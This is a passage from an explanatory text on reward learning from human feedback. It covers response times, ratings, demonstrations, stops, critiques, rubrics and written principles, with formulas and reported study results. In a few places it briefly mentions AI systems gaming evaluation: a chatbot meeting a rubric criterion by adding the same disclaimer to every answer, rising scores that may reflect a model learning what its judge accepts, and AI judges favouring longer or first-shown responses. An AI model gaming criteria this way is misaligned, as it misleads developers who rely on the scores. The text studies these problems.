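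$$\text{mean choice} = 2\sigma(g)-1, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{2\sigma(g)-1}{2g}, \qquad \frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean time}} = 2g$$

| Utility gap | Share choosing A | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.462 | 0.231 | 2 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.905 | 0.151 | 6 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.083 | 12 |

Response times help most when choices are nearly certain. As the gap grows from 3 to 6, the share choosing A rises by less than five percentage points, but the mean response time falls by 45%. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that for linear rewards, the error of an estimate based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The error grows much more slowly when the estimate also uses response times.

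The formula holds for averages, not for single answers. Dividing one choice by its response time gives an enormous value when someone answers very quickly. Sun and colleagues average over several people and assume they share the same utilities. Sawarni and colleagues instead train a model to predict the average time for each pair, and design the loss so that small prediction errors have little effect on the learned reward. Their method did better than learning from choices alone in every setting they tried, including one with images from a real preference dataset. But they simulated all the response times with the drift-diffusion model, so these tests show only that the method works if people behave as that model describes.

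Sun and colleagues also used real response times from 42 people choosing between food options, each of which offered one of two foods at random. They had a small language model predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones, with or without response times. For people unlike those in the training data, including response times raised accuracy from 58.1% to 60.5% with four earlier choices, and from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16.

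Sun and colleagues argue that a model can't adapt correctly to new people from choices alone, but their proof covers only a simplified transformer that applies one fixed linear rule to an average of the person's choices. A more flexible method can, in principle, recover a person's linear reward from enough varied comparisons.

### What else slows people down

Comparing two chatbot responses may take several minutes of reading, while choosing between foods takes little. Annotators also differ in caution, which the drift-diffusion model represents by placing the decision boundaries at $\pm a$, with a larger $a$ for a more cautious annotator. The mean choice divided by the mean time equals $g/a$, where $g$ is the drift rate, so a careful annotator appears to have weaker preferences than a hasty one with the same utilities.

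ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues propose, tries to reduce these problems by using only the order of response times within a group of similar items. For example, it can compare one annotator's times on texts of similar length. Suppose she made one choice quickly and another slowly, and the reward model gives the chosen responses leads of $s_1$ and $s_2$ over the rejected ones. Training then raises the probability of the order "fast, slow, no preference":

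$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero. Ranking it last pushes both leads above zero, and ranking the fast choice first pushes $s_1$ above $s_2$. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators judged about 10,000 pairs of responses, with each pair judged four times. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models with different measures of preference strength and scored them on RewardBench 2, a separate test.

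| Measure of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Annotator's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response time did no better than a random order. Within each annotator's work, it had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text but only −0.08 with how far the four annotators agreed, or −0.05 after controlling for length. MultiPref's recorded times also include the time annotators spent judging which response was more helpful, truthful and harmless and writing justifications. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response time may be more useful in datasets with a simpler task, and that some fast annotators may have done poor work, in which case ResponseRank would treat their careless choices as strong preferences.

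Agreement worked better, matching the Bradley–Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring it took four judgments per pair, so the total number of judgments was nearly three times as high. Agreement between people is also a measure of how often they choose one option over the other, so it would again be high for an obvious misspelling.

Response time has the same weakness even in theory. In the drift-diffusion model, how quickly people choose and how often they choose one response over the other both depend on the same gap, which reflects how easily they can tell which response is better. An annotator who spots a misspelling at once will choose quickly, but if she stops to look up the safe dose of a painkiller, the delay will look like a weak preference.

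### Ratings against choices

A cheaper way to measure strength is to ask annotators whether one response is slightly or much better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use stored personal information, tested how stable such answers are. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. This suggests the labels reflect real differences in strength, but with so few cases the gap could be due to chance. In the MultiPref experiment, using stated strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

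Annotators can also rate each response separately. Ratings can show that both responses are bad, which a comparison can't. Ali and colleagues found that five-point ratings gave better training results than the same ratings merged into fewer categories. But the points on a scale don't represent fixed amounts of quality, so a response rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1, and a strict rater's 3 may mean the same as a lenient rater's 4.

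Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, calculate how many raters are needed to rank responses given these differences in strictness. In their model, everyone agrees on the quality of each response, but each rater approves only responses above a personal threshold. Suppose two responses have qualities of 0.75 and 0.80, and thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only the 5% of raters with thresholds between 0.75 and 0.80 will rate the responses differently, while anyone could say which is better in a direct comparison. Villemaud and colleagues prove that a nearly perfect ranking of $n$ items needs a number of raters proportional to $n^2$, compared with about $n \log n$ comparisons. For 100 responses, ignoring constant factors, that means 10,000 raters or several hundred comparisons.

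The result concerns only the order of the responses. Under the same assumptions, the share of raters who approve a response equals its quality, so enough ratings also show how far apart two responses are in quality. In the model, comparisons can't show this because everyone chooses the better response, however small the difference. Real comparisons are noisier, and real raters may disagree about quality as well as strictness.

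People's ratings and choices can also conflict, which psychologists call a preference reversal. Such conflicts are one sign that people construct preferences when asked. In a classic 1971 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people often chose a bet with a high chance of a small win over one with a low chance of a large win, yet put a higher price on the second bet. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money. An annotator might likewise choose a short answer that solves her problem but rate a long one higher because it is more detailed.

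CardinalPrefs can't show such reversals within a pair, because annotators first ranked the two responses and then stated what they would pay to move from the worse to the better. The experiment with three prompts gives some indication of how often payments and choices conflict. In 39 of its 401 trials (about 10%), the annotator's payments favoured one model but she said she preferred the other. She may have added up the prompts badly when choosing a model, or she may have named amounts that didn't reflect what she cared about. There is no other record of her true preference, so a developer has to decide whether asking for a choice or asking for a payment is closer to the decision at hand. Choosing between two drafts is like making a comparison, while deciding which of two faults to fix first is more like setting a price.

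## Demonstrations, corrections and other acts as feedback

People can show what they want by doing something, without giving a verdict. The tenant in the deposit example might write the letter to her landlord herself. This is a demonstration, an example of the behaviour she wants from the system. Rewriting a paragraph of the chatbot's draft is a correction, and interrupting the system while it is working is a stop signal. She also leaves evidence in ordinary use, such as when she copies one draft into an email and ignores another, even if she does not mean to teach the system anything.

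### One formula for many acts

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all these acts as choices from a set of options, which often exists only in the system's model of the person. Let $C$ be the set of options and let $\psi$ (psi), the grounding function, translate each option into something the system could do. If $r$ is the person's reward function, the probability that she chooses option $c$ is

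$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

As before, $\beta$ measures how strongly choices depend on reward. When the options are two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The other acts differ only in their options and in how those options map to behaviour.

| Act | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two responses shown | The response itself |
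| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | The behaviour she demonstrates |
| Correction | Every change she could have made | The original behaviour, adjusted to fit the change |
| Stop | Stop the system or let it continue | What it has done so far followed by nothing, or its full plan |
| Traces of ordinary use | Every state she could have left things in | Past behaviour that leads to that state |

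The last row covers cases such as a spotless carpet beside a paved path. A robot that has never seen anyone walk past can infer that people avoid the carpet, because otherwise it would show wear.

### What an emergency stop means

The system observes the act but usually has to guess the options. Suppose an AI agent working for the tenant is about to send her landlord a threatening letter, and she presses stop. The developer thinks it equally likely that she wants a polite letter and that she wants no letter at all. Sending nothing is worth 0 to her and the threatening letter is worth −2. A polite letter is worth 2 if she wants one and −2 if she doesn't. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives:

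| Assumed options | Chance of a stop if she wants a polite letter | Chance of a stop if she wants no letter | Chance that she wants no letter, given the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, continue | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Stop, continue, edit politely | 12% | 79% | 87% |

If she could have edited the letter, her decision to stop the agent instead is strong evidence that she wants no letter. But if she never noticed the edit button, or had only two seconds to react, her stopping the agent is not evidence of whether she wants no letter or a different one. A developer who wrongly assumes that she considered editing would build an agent that gives up on letters she would have liked.

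Jeon and colleagues tested this kind of inference in a simulation where a person could either correct a robot's route or switch the robot off. The robot learned better when it took account of the type of feedback the person hadn't used, provided the person chose sensibly between the two. When the simulated person chose at random, the same inference distorted the robot's beliefs and made it behave worse.

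*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the problem with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They then simulated people demonstrating routes across grids containing lava. The robot's assumed set of routes differed from the set the person actually chose from, and the researchers measured how much reward was lost as a result. The median loss was zero for every kind of error. When the two sets overlapped and both contained the best route, the average loss was also about zero. When the robot assumed all the person's real options plus a better one, the average was 0.23. When it also left out some of the real options,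 the average was 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7. In the worst cases, the person picked the least bad of several poor routes, but every alternative in the robot's assumed set was better, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long route with plenty of lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming a larger set of options may be safer, because it makes the most extreme errors less likely. But the peanut mistake comes from assuming a set that is too large, and so does the loss of 0.67 in their one experiment with a realistic bias, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal.

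### How much one judgment can tell

A demonstration seems to carry more information than a comparison. To make this precise, we can measure how much an act is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward function. If eight reward functions are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers can identify the right one. The expected reduction from observing a choice $c$ is

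$$I = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid r)}{P(c)}\right]$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of that choice averaged over all the reward functions still considered possible.

A choice among $n$ options can't provide more than $\log_2 n$ bits, so a comparison without errors gives at most 1 bit and a choice among eight responses at most 3. Errors reduce these figures sharply. If a comparison is right 75% of the time, it gives at most

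$$1 - \left(0.75 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.75} + 0.25 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.25}\right) \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If independent errors caused all their disagreement, each annotator was right about 84% of the time, and each comparison gave at most 0.36 bits of information.

These are upper limits, and a question approaches its limit only if the system can't predict the answer. The system learns almost nothing by asking whether a person prefers correct spelling.

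A developer choosing between feedback types also has to compare how much each yields per minute of the annotator's time. Suppose a comparison takes half a minute and picking the best of eight responses takes four minutes. The table assumes that each option is equally likely to be the best and that errors are spread evenly over the other options.

| Judgment | Bits | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|
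| Comparison, always right | 1 | 2 |
| Comparison, right 75% of the time | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Best of eight, always right | 3 | 0.75 |
| Best of eight, right 75% of the time | 1.49 | 0.37 |
| Best of eight, right 50% of the time | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The larger choice gives about eight times as much information as the comparison when both are right 75% of the time, but it also takes eight times as long. If having more options makes people less accurate, comparisons give more information for the time spent. A demonstration can in principle provide far more. Someone who moves in one of four directions at each of 20 steps chooses among $4^{20}$ routes, which can convey at most 40 bits. But most of those steps reveal little, because any sensible person would take them.

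If a developer expects 10% of users to stop an agent, observing whether one user does so provides at most 0.47 bits of information and takes none of the user's time. But if the user lets the agent continue, the developer learns something from this only if the user was watching.

Jeon and colleagues compared demonstrations and comparisons in simulated grids where the reward depended on three colours. Demonstrations ruled out many possible rewards at first but soon added little, while comparisons worked more slowly and gave finer distinctions. The best strategy began with demonstrations and moved to comparisons, an order that other researchers had already chosen by hand for robot motion and Atari games. OpenAI's InstructGPT team also started with demonstrations, in the form of answers written by its contractors. However, the feedback in Jeon and colleagues' simulations had no errors, and they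 treated a demonstration as taking the same effort as a comparison.

Bits also measure only uncertainty, so, like a count of wins, they ignore how much is at stake.

### Tests on control tasks

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. The experiments used ten simulated environments, six with walking, running or swimming bodies, one with a robot arm and three with cars on roads. A program generated all the feedback from the environments' true rewards and from expert policies. For each type, the researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 examples and used that model to train a new policy.

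Other types often matched or beat ordinary comparisons. The two descriptive types generally did best, though demonstrations worked best in the swimming task. Descriptions were also the most robust to added noise. However, each "description" here was the average true reward of a group of similar situations and actions. Ten thousand of these nearly reproduce the reward function, which no annotator could do. The demonstrations were also unusually easy to obtain, because an expert policy produced them on demand.

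Reward models learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated less with the true reward but could still train good policies. In the humanoid task, policies came close to expert performance even though the reward models matched the true reward relatively poorly. A learned reward can thus be wrong about many situations and still lead to the right behaviour.

Metz and colleagues combined the feedback types by averaging the six reward models. The combination matched the best single type in one running task but did no better than the average type in a walking task.

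*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines types of feedback in a more principled way than averaging separate reward models. It fits one reward function to all the feedback. Each type has its own formula for how likely a person is to produce it, and the method multiplies these probabilities, so nobody has to set by hand how much a demonstration counts relative to a rating.

Their formula for stops differs from the one Jeon and colleagues use. Let $\Delta_t$ be how much worse the action at step $t$ was than the best one available. The chance of a stop at step $\tau$, if there hasn't been one already, is

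$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\tau-t} \Delta_t\right)$$

where $\lambda$ now measures the person's impatience and $\rho$ how long she remembers mistakes. The stop is therefore evidence that the system has already behaved badly, whereas for Jeon and colleagues it is evidence that the rest of the plan would be worse than doing nothing. Someone who stops a robot after it breaks a vase fits the first account better, and someone who stops it just before it hits the vase fits the second.

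Baur and colleagues simulated comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops in three small grids and three standard control tasks. A score of 100 means a policy trained on the learned reward did about as well as one trained on the true reward, and 0 means it did no better than random behaviour. In two of the control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, at least one feedback type alone scored above 99, which left little room for improvement. The table shows the other four tasks. In the columns marked "equal", every method had the same total number of feedback items.

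| Task | Best single type | All four | Best single type, equal | Best pair, equal | All four, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 (stops) | 100.0 | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with rare rewards | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 100.0 | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 (comparisons) | 95.3 | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 | 46.3 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 93.5 | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 | 112.4 |

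Using all four types did best in the first comparison in the grids, but the full mixture had 385 items per grid, while comparisons alone had 64. With 64 items in total, the full mixture fell 29 to 37 points behind the best pair, which was demonstrations and ratings in the first two grids and comparisons and ratings in the third. Some of the gap may be luck, since the standard errors reach 12 points and the best pair is the highest scorer of six. The researchers also used an automatic search to divide the budget between types. It probably failed to find a good split, because it could have given nearly everything to the best pair. Even so, the result is a reason to avoid collecting a little of every type.

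### From control tasks to language models

Neither team tested language models or feedback from real people, and both name real human feedback as a next step. The formula, the limits on information and the general finding that feedback types have different blind spots apply to text as well as to robots, but the rankings of the types probably don't.

Preferences are harder to infer from a written answer than from a route through a grid, partly because a grid has a known set of routes and few things to care about, while nobody can list the answers a person might have written. A contractor who writes a decent reply to a question about a deposit has not searched all possible replies and found the best. If the system assumes she has, it will treat her accidental choices of wording as preferences. People can also often judge answers they couldn't write, which makes demonstrations less useful as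 models improve.

Stops are ambiguous too. A chatbot user may stop a reply because it is wrong, because she already has what she needs, or because she has to leave. The simulated stops in *MAVRL* depended only on how bad the system's actions were.

The control tasks are a closer guide to agents that carry out many steps on a computer, such as filling in forms or changing files. A user can interrupt such an agent at a particular step or undo a particular action. The timing of an interruption helps locate the problem, though the user's reasons for stepping in still need interpreting.

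### When the model of the person is wrong

Even a correct model of the person leaves some questions open. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a feedback type as a function $f$ that turns the true reward $R^*$ into data. With unlimited data, a learner could still end up with any reward $R'$ for which $f(R') = f(R^*)$. If $g$ is what the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy, the feedback is guaranteed to be sufficient when

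$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

for every possible $R'$ and $R^*$. The remaining ambiguity is then harmless.

For example, we can attach a bonus $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$, pay it when the agent arrives and take it back when the agent leaves. With a discount factor $\gamma$ for later rewards, moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ then earns

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

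This never changes which policies are best, so a developer who only wants the best policy doesn't need to know whether the true reward is $R$ or $R'$.

Other ambiguities become harmful when the system moves to a new setting. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a table and a person. Many reward functions produced the right movements in two training environments, but some led to bad movements in two new environments. One improved movement and one comparison then ruled out the harmful reward functions.

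This approach also gives "more information" a second meaning. One feedback type is strictly less ambiguous than another if it separates every pair of rewards that the other separates, and at least one more. Skalse and colleagues show that this ranks types only partially. Two types may each separate pairs that the other doesn't, so neither is better for every purpose and collecting both can help.

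All of this assumes that the function $f$ is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the system has to learn both what a person wants and how she turns wants into actions. They call the second part a planner, and prove that any behaviour fits any reward, given a suitable planner. The tenant's request for a letter fits a person who wants her deposit back and acts sensibly, but it also fits someone who wants to lose the deposit and always does the opposite of what would serve her. The choice formula has the same problem, because reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $r$ leaves every prediction unchanged.

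Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the strange explanations by preferring simpler ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both planner and reward adds only a few symbols to the program. An explanation in which the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does is simpler still, because the program only has to describe her behaviour. A realistic account of human biases is much longer. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language, but choosing a language that favours the sensible explanation would mean assuming the answer instead of inferring it from the data.

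They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or planning that observation alone can't supply. But they point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people already share such assumptions. For example, a developer who sets $\beta$ above zero assumes that people choose what they want more often than not. The theorem shows that behaviour can't prove this assumption, though it may still be true.

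In practice, the errors are likely to be smaller, but they can still do damage. Baur and colleagues tested their method on nearly random demonstrators ($\beta = 0.1$) but assumed they were nearly perfect ($\beta = 10$). Suppose a demonstrator takes an action worth 0.5 less than the best one. With $\beta = 0.1$, she does this almost as often as she takes the best action. With $\beta = 10$, she would do it less than once for every 148 times she took the best action, so the method rates the action as probably good.

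With this error, the score of the full mixture fell from 100 to 38 in the cliff grid and from 100 to 50 in the grid with rare rewards, even though each mixture contained only one demonstration and 384 other items. Correctly modelled comparisons alone had scored 59 and 80, so the developer would have done better to discard the demonstration, ratings and stops. With errors about the other three types, the mixture kept at least 90% of its score in both grids.

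A developer can catch some of these mistakes by checking predictions against new behaviour. A model that assumes near-perfect demonstrators will predict careless ones poorly, and if a person does something outside the assumed set of options, the set is wrong. But no such check can expose a reversed reward paired with a reversed planner, because the two together predict exactly what the person does.

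## Explanations, rubrics and written principles as feedback

When someone picks a response or stops an agent, a developer has to guess why. People can also state their reason, which affects how their verdict should apply to other cases. Suppose two annotators both choose response A in the deposit example, the first because it contains a letter she can send today and the second because it explains that ordinary wear often does not count as damage. A new response, D, gives the same explanation but no letter. The first annotator's reason makes D no better than B, which only advises seeing a lawyer, while the second's makes it as good as A.

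The choice alone can't settle this. Let a response score $w_1$ for an explanation and $w_2$ for a letter, so that A scores $w_1+w_2$, B scores 0 and D scores $w_1$. Choosing A over B suggests only that $w_1+w_2$ is positive. Training that starts with both weights at zero raises them equally, so D scores halfway between A and B, where neither annotator would put it.

People can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and who explained each answer. The researchers sorted the explanations into eight types of reasoning. When all four annotators gave the same answer, agreement between their types of reasoning was 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in another, where 1 is full agreement. In the second dataset, it was still 0.54 when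 the four gave three different answers. The annotators were judging meaning rather than stating preferences, and the 0.62 comes from only about 25 items.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reason can help. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, so within each task colour matched the choices just as well as size did. The researchers then swapped the colours. A reward model trained only on choices ranked 60% of the new picking examples correctly, compared with 82% for one that also received the reason "the cube is larger".

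The method turns the reason into a direction in the space where the model represents behaviour. It splits each representation into a part along that direction and a remainder, and trains the model to explain the choice using only the first part. A simpler method that treated the reasons as an extra training target reached only 62%, so the gain depends on how the reasons are used to learn the reward. Reasons for a quarter of the choices were enough to reach 78%. With four tasks instead of two, the gain in the picking task shrank to about seven points, and accuracy in a pulling task fell from 91% to 86%. A program supplied all the choices and reasons, so every reason was true, whereas real annotators may not know why they chose as they did.

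### Critiques attached to a choice

Developers of language models usually turn critiques into rewards with a generative reward model, a language model that assesses two responses in writing and then names the better one. They often train it by rewarding it when it names the response that people chose. But there are only two options, so it can name the right one even when its written assessment is flawed.

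*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* therefore adds a bonus when the model makes the right choice and the main arguments of its critique overlap enough with those in a human critique. By this test, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. Some of these critiques may have contained a good reason that the human didn't mention, as with the two deposit annotators. The test matched the researchers' own verdicts on 92% of the 49 critiques they checked.

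They then trained one chatbot with the new reward model and another with a reward model that had learned from choices alone. AI judges preferred the first chatbot's answers in 52% of comparisons and the second's in 39%. The evidence on the reward model itself is weaker. The researchers report that the bonus raised the smaller model's average accuracy over seven tests by 3.2 percentage points, but the seven scores they list imply a gain of only 1.9. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the method on two other models. With one model, the method scored 66.3% and training on choices alone scored 65.9%. With the other, the scores were 67.2% and 67.4%.

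Cost is another obstacle, because few preference datasets contain written critiques. Community Alignment, whose annotators explained some of their choices, is an exception.

### Labels on parts of a response

An annotator can also point to the part of a response that she likes or dislikes. If the explanation in the deposit answer is sound but the letter is rude, she can mark the letter as the part to change.

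In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators mark passages in long answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tick reasons from a list. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a training pair in which the new version was preferred to the previous one. The researchers got 1,303 pairs from 277 answers and trained the model on these pairs using a method related to DPO.

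Human judges gave the resulting model an Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses, of 1634. A model trained on ordinary choices between two answers scored 1465. The 169-point gap implies that the first model would beat the second about 73% of the time, but the 95% interval for the gap is wide, from 4 to 247 points. Marking passages took annotators only 9% longer than choosing between two answers, probably because reading the long answers took most of the time in either case.

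The number of pairs explains little of the gain, since a model trained on just 277 of the rewrites scored 1620. But the researchers did not test a model that rewrote its answers without human labels, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed. Annotators also rarely marked the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't disagreement, because nobody had to mark every fault. That is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the labels how many people share a complaint.

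*Text2Grad* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which a reward model writes a critique of a response and labels passages in it as positive or negative. Training then rewards or penalizes the words in those passages instead of giving the whole response a single score.

### Rubrics

A rubric lists the criteria a response should meet. In the version that *RubricArmor* (2026) sets out, a language model checks each of $m$ criteria and records $v_i = 1$ for a pass or $v_i = 0$ for a fail. The reward is the share of passes:

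$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i$$

A rubric for the deposit question might require an explanation of ordinary wear, a draft letter, a request for an itemised bill, a polite tone and no invented laws. If the five criteria count equally, a response that fails only on tone scores 0.8, and so does one that fails only by citing a law that doesn't exist, even though the invented law could do the tenant much more harm. Giving the criteria different weights would fix this, but someone has to decide how much worse an invented law is than a rude sentence. Pairwise choices don't record how much worse one failure is than another either.

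Rubrics can work well as rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models trained with rubric rewards did significantly better than models trained on a judge's single overall rating. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment on 402 prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria for each. The average rubric score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the fourth and fifth. The same AI judge supplied both the reward and these scores, so the rise could partly reflect the model learning what that judge accepts. For this reason, the researchers also had a second judge grade the responses.

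Li and colleagues compared preference labels alone with labels plus rubrics. They had 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of them with human critiques. Another language model turned the critiques into lists of key points, and a rubric writer learned from these lists to produce key points for the other comparisons. During training, a checker counted how many points the reward model's critique got right ($m$), left out ($u$) or got wrong ($e$). Correct choices then earned a bonus in proportion to

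$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The finished reward model doesn't need the rubrics. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, average accuracy on seven tests was 70.3%, compared with 67.4% for training on labels alone. The researchers then used both reward models to train the same small chatbot:

| Source of the chatbot's reward | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
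|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Preference labels alone | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Preference labels and rubrics | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

AI judges score the last two tests, but IFEval uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions such as a word limit. The rubrics helped with 18 more of IFEval's 541 prompts than labels alone did. The gains are consistent but modest, and Li and colleagues report no margins of error.

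The method still relied heavily on preference labels. When the researchers stopped training the rubric writer after it had learned from the human critiques, the reward model's average accuracy was only 66.7%, slightly below that of a model trained on labels alone. The rubrics helped only after the rubric writer was trained further, mainly on preference labels, to produce points that favour critiques with the right choice.

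Other rubrics come entirely from preference data. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics for each pair of responses and checks whether they support the original choice. In the deposit example, "contains a letter" and "explains the rule on wear" would both pass this check. The rubric states one of these two reasons, but we can't tell from the choice whether it was the annotator's reason.

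### Written principles and AI-written labels

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a constitution as a general source of criteria and a rubric as its version for one prompt. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and developers train it on the rewrites. A model then compares pairs of responses according to a principle, and developers train a reward model on its choices, as they would on human choices. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions by authority, so OpenAI's rules override developers' instructions, which override users' requests.

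In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used AI-written labels to build a large preference dataset from a small set of human judgments. For each pair of responses, a language model wrote a guideline describing what a good answer needed. People checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines and AI tools but making the final judgment themselves. Other language models then labelled similar pairs, with the human verdicts as examples. After eight rounds, an automatic process expanded the dataset to 26 million pairs.

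The researchers used these pairs to train ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models. One with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o as a judge. It led by 13.6 points on JudgeBench, which has verifiable answers, but by only 2.9 points on a test of real people's preferences. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how well current models would judge. The result suggests that a limited amount of careful human work can guide very many AI labels, particularly where answers can be right or wrong.

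### Do principles avoid the problems of preference?

Someone has to choose the written principles that a developer might hope will replace people's inconsistent choices with a stable standard. Halpern and colleagues point out that choosing principles already combines people's preferences, and the same applies to rubrics. A person who lists "polite tone" but leaves out "encourages the tenant to stand firm" is favoring one view of a good response over another.

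Principles also conflict, and the training method may settle the conflict without anyone noticing. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, the judging model applied one of 16 principles, chosen at random, to each comparison. If ten of them favour response A, six favour B, and the model applies each one correctly, it will choose A 62.5% of the time. A developer who includes two versions of the same principle therefore doubles the chance that it is applied.

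Preferences return in a third way when a model interprets a principle. If the principle is to choose the more helpful response, the judging model has to interpret "helpful", and it may rely on what it learned from earlier preference training. AI judges can also favour longer responses or the one they see first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a well-known prompt that instructs the judge to ignore length and order, but this doesn't guarantee that the judge will. Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the responses and combined the verdicts of several models, which should reduce the effect of order and of any one model's quirks, but not of a bias that all the models share.

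Shan and Shao identify two further problems. Words can drift in meaning, and responses can exploit the wording of a criterion. For example, a chatbot might satisfy a criterion about acknowledging uncertainty by adding the same disclaimer to every answer.

### Principles from the public

Developers can ask the public to help choose the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to write principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. The organisers kept statements that had support across the groups, merged similar ones and edited them into a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own.

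Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. So public input can change a model without making it less capable. But the organisers' filter removed statements that divided the groups, and a developer most needs to know whose view should prevail when groups disagree.

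In a different exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank responses to contested prompts, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. It changed the document in response to some of the disagreements but declined to make other changes. The participants therefore supplied evidence about public opinion, in Coyne's terms, but had no authority over the result.

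### Principles that people can read and dispute

Defenders of written principles can accept all this and reply that people can at least read the principles and argue about them. If a college-advice chatbot follows the rule "mention financial aid whenever a student might qualify", parents, students and advisers can object to the rule, propose exceptions or point to conversations that break it. If a reward model has instead learned to give answers about the Pell Grant low scores, they have no statement to dispute, because nobody can tell from reading the model's weights which answers it will score low.

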